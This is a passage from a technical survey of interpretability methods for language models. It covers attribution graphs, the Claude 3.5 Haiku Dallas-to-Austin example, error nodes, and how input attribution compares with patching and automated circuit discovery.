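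### Attribution graphs

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs to trace the steps between input words and an output. Barez and colleagues include this work among recent discoveries of circuits in large language models, and compare such research with attempts in the 1990s to extract simple state machines from recurrent networks.

The method first trains a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks that is made of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, it fixes the attention weights and the normalisation at the values they had in the original model. Between one feature and the next, the computation is then linear. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ and feature $j$ receives the total input $z_j$, the edge between them has the strength

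$$A_{i\to j} = a_i\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial a_i}$$

This is gradient times input again, and it is exact here because no non-linear step remains between the two features. The edges into a feature therefore add up to its input, apart from constants. The graph runs from the token embeddings to the logits, and the researchers remove weak edges to make it readable.

In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Input attribution could show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered for the answer "Austin". The graph also contained features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests that the model identified the state first. The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

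However, the graph describes the substitute, which doesn't reproduce the original perfectly. Separate error nodes represent what the features miss. These errors can matter a great deal. In the Pythia-70M experiments, removing the corresponding errors from the vectors passed between layers severely damaged the model's performance. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended to one word rather than another.

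### Which parts matter, and how the model uses them

The main criticism of input attribution is that it shows which words matter but not how the model uses them. The Dallas example supports this criticism. So do the two toy models, which get identical word scores for "not good" even though only one has learned negation.

Input attribution needs much less preparation than patching. A developer can compute the gradient norm for a single text, without choosing a baseline, and then change a suspicious word to check the result. Patching requires a matching second prompt, a decision about which components to study, and often many examples. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that their experiments covered only single-token predictions with ready-made prompt pairs, and they leave free text and cases without a known second prompt to future work.

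Mechanistic methods also have the problems of the attribution formulas they reuse. The second prompt is a baseline, so changing it changes the result. Gradients understate the importance of components when attention is saturated, as they do for words when a network is saturated. Mixing two prompts' embeddings produces vectors that fall between real words, which Sanyal and Ren objected to in input attribution. Validation is no easier than it is for input attribution. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that a circuit can recover more than the full model's logit difference, and that its score depends on how one removes the rest of the model.

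This criticism can also apply to circuits. A ranked list of a thousand edges shows which connections matter, but researchers still have to find out what information they carry. Lakretz and colleagues did this for two units by examining their gates, their output weights and the unit that controls them. Automatic circuit discovery speeds up the search for components but leaves most of this interpretation to be done.
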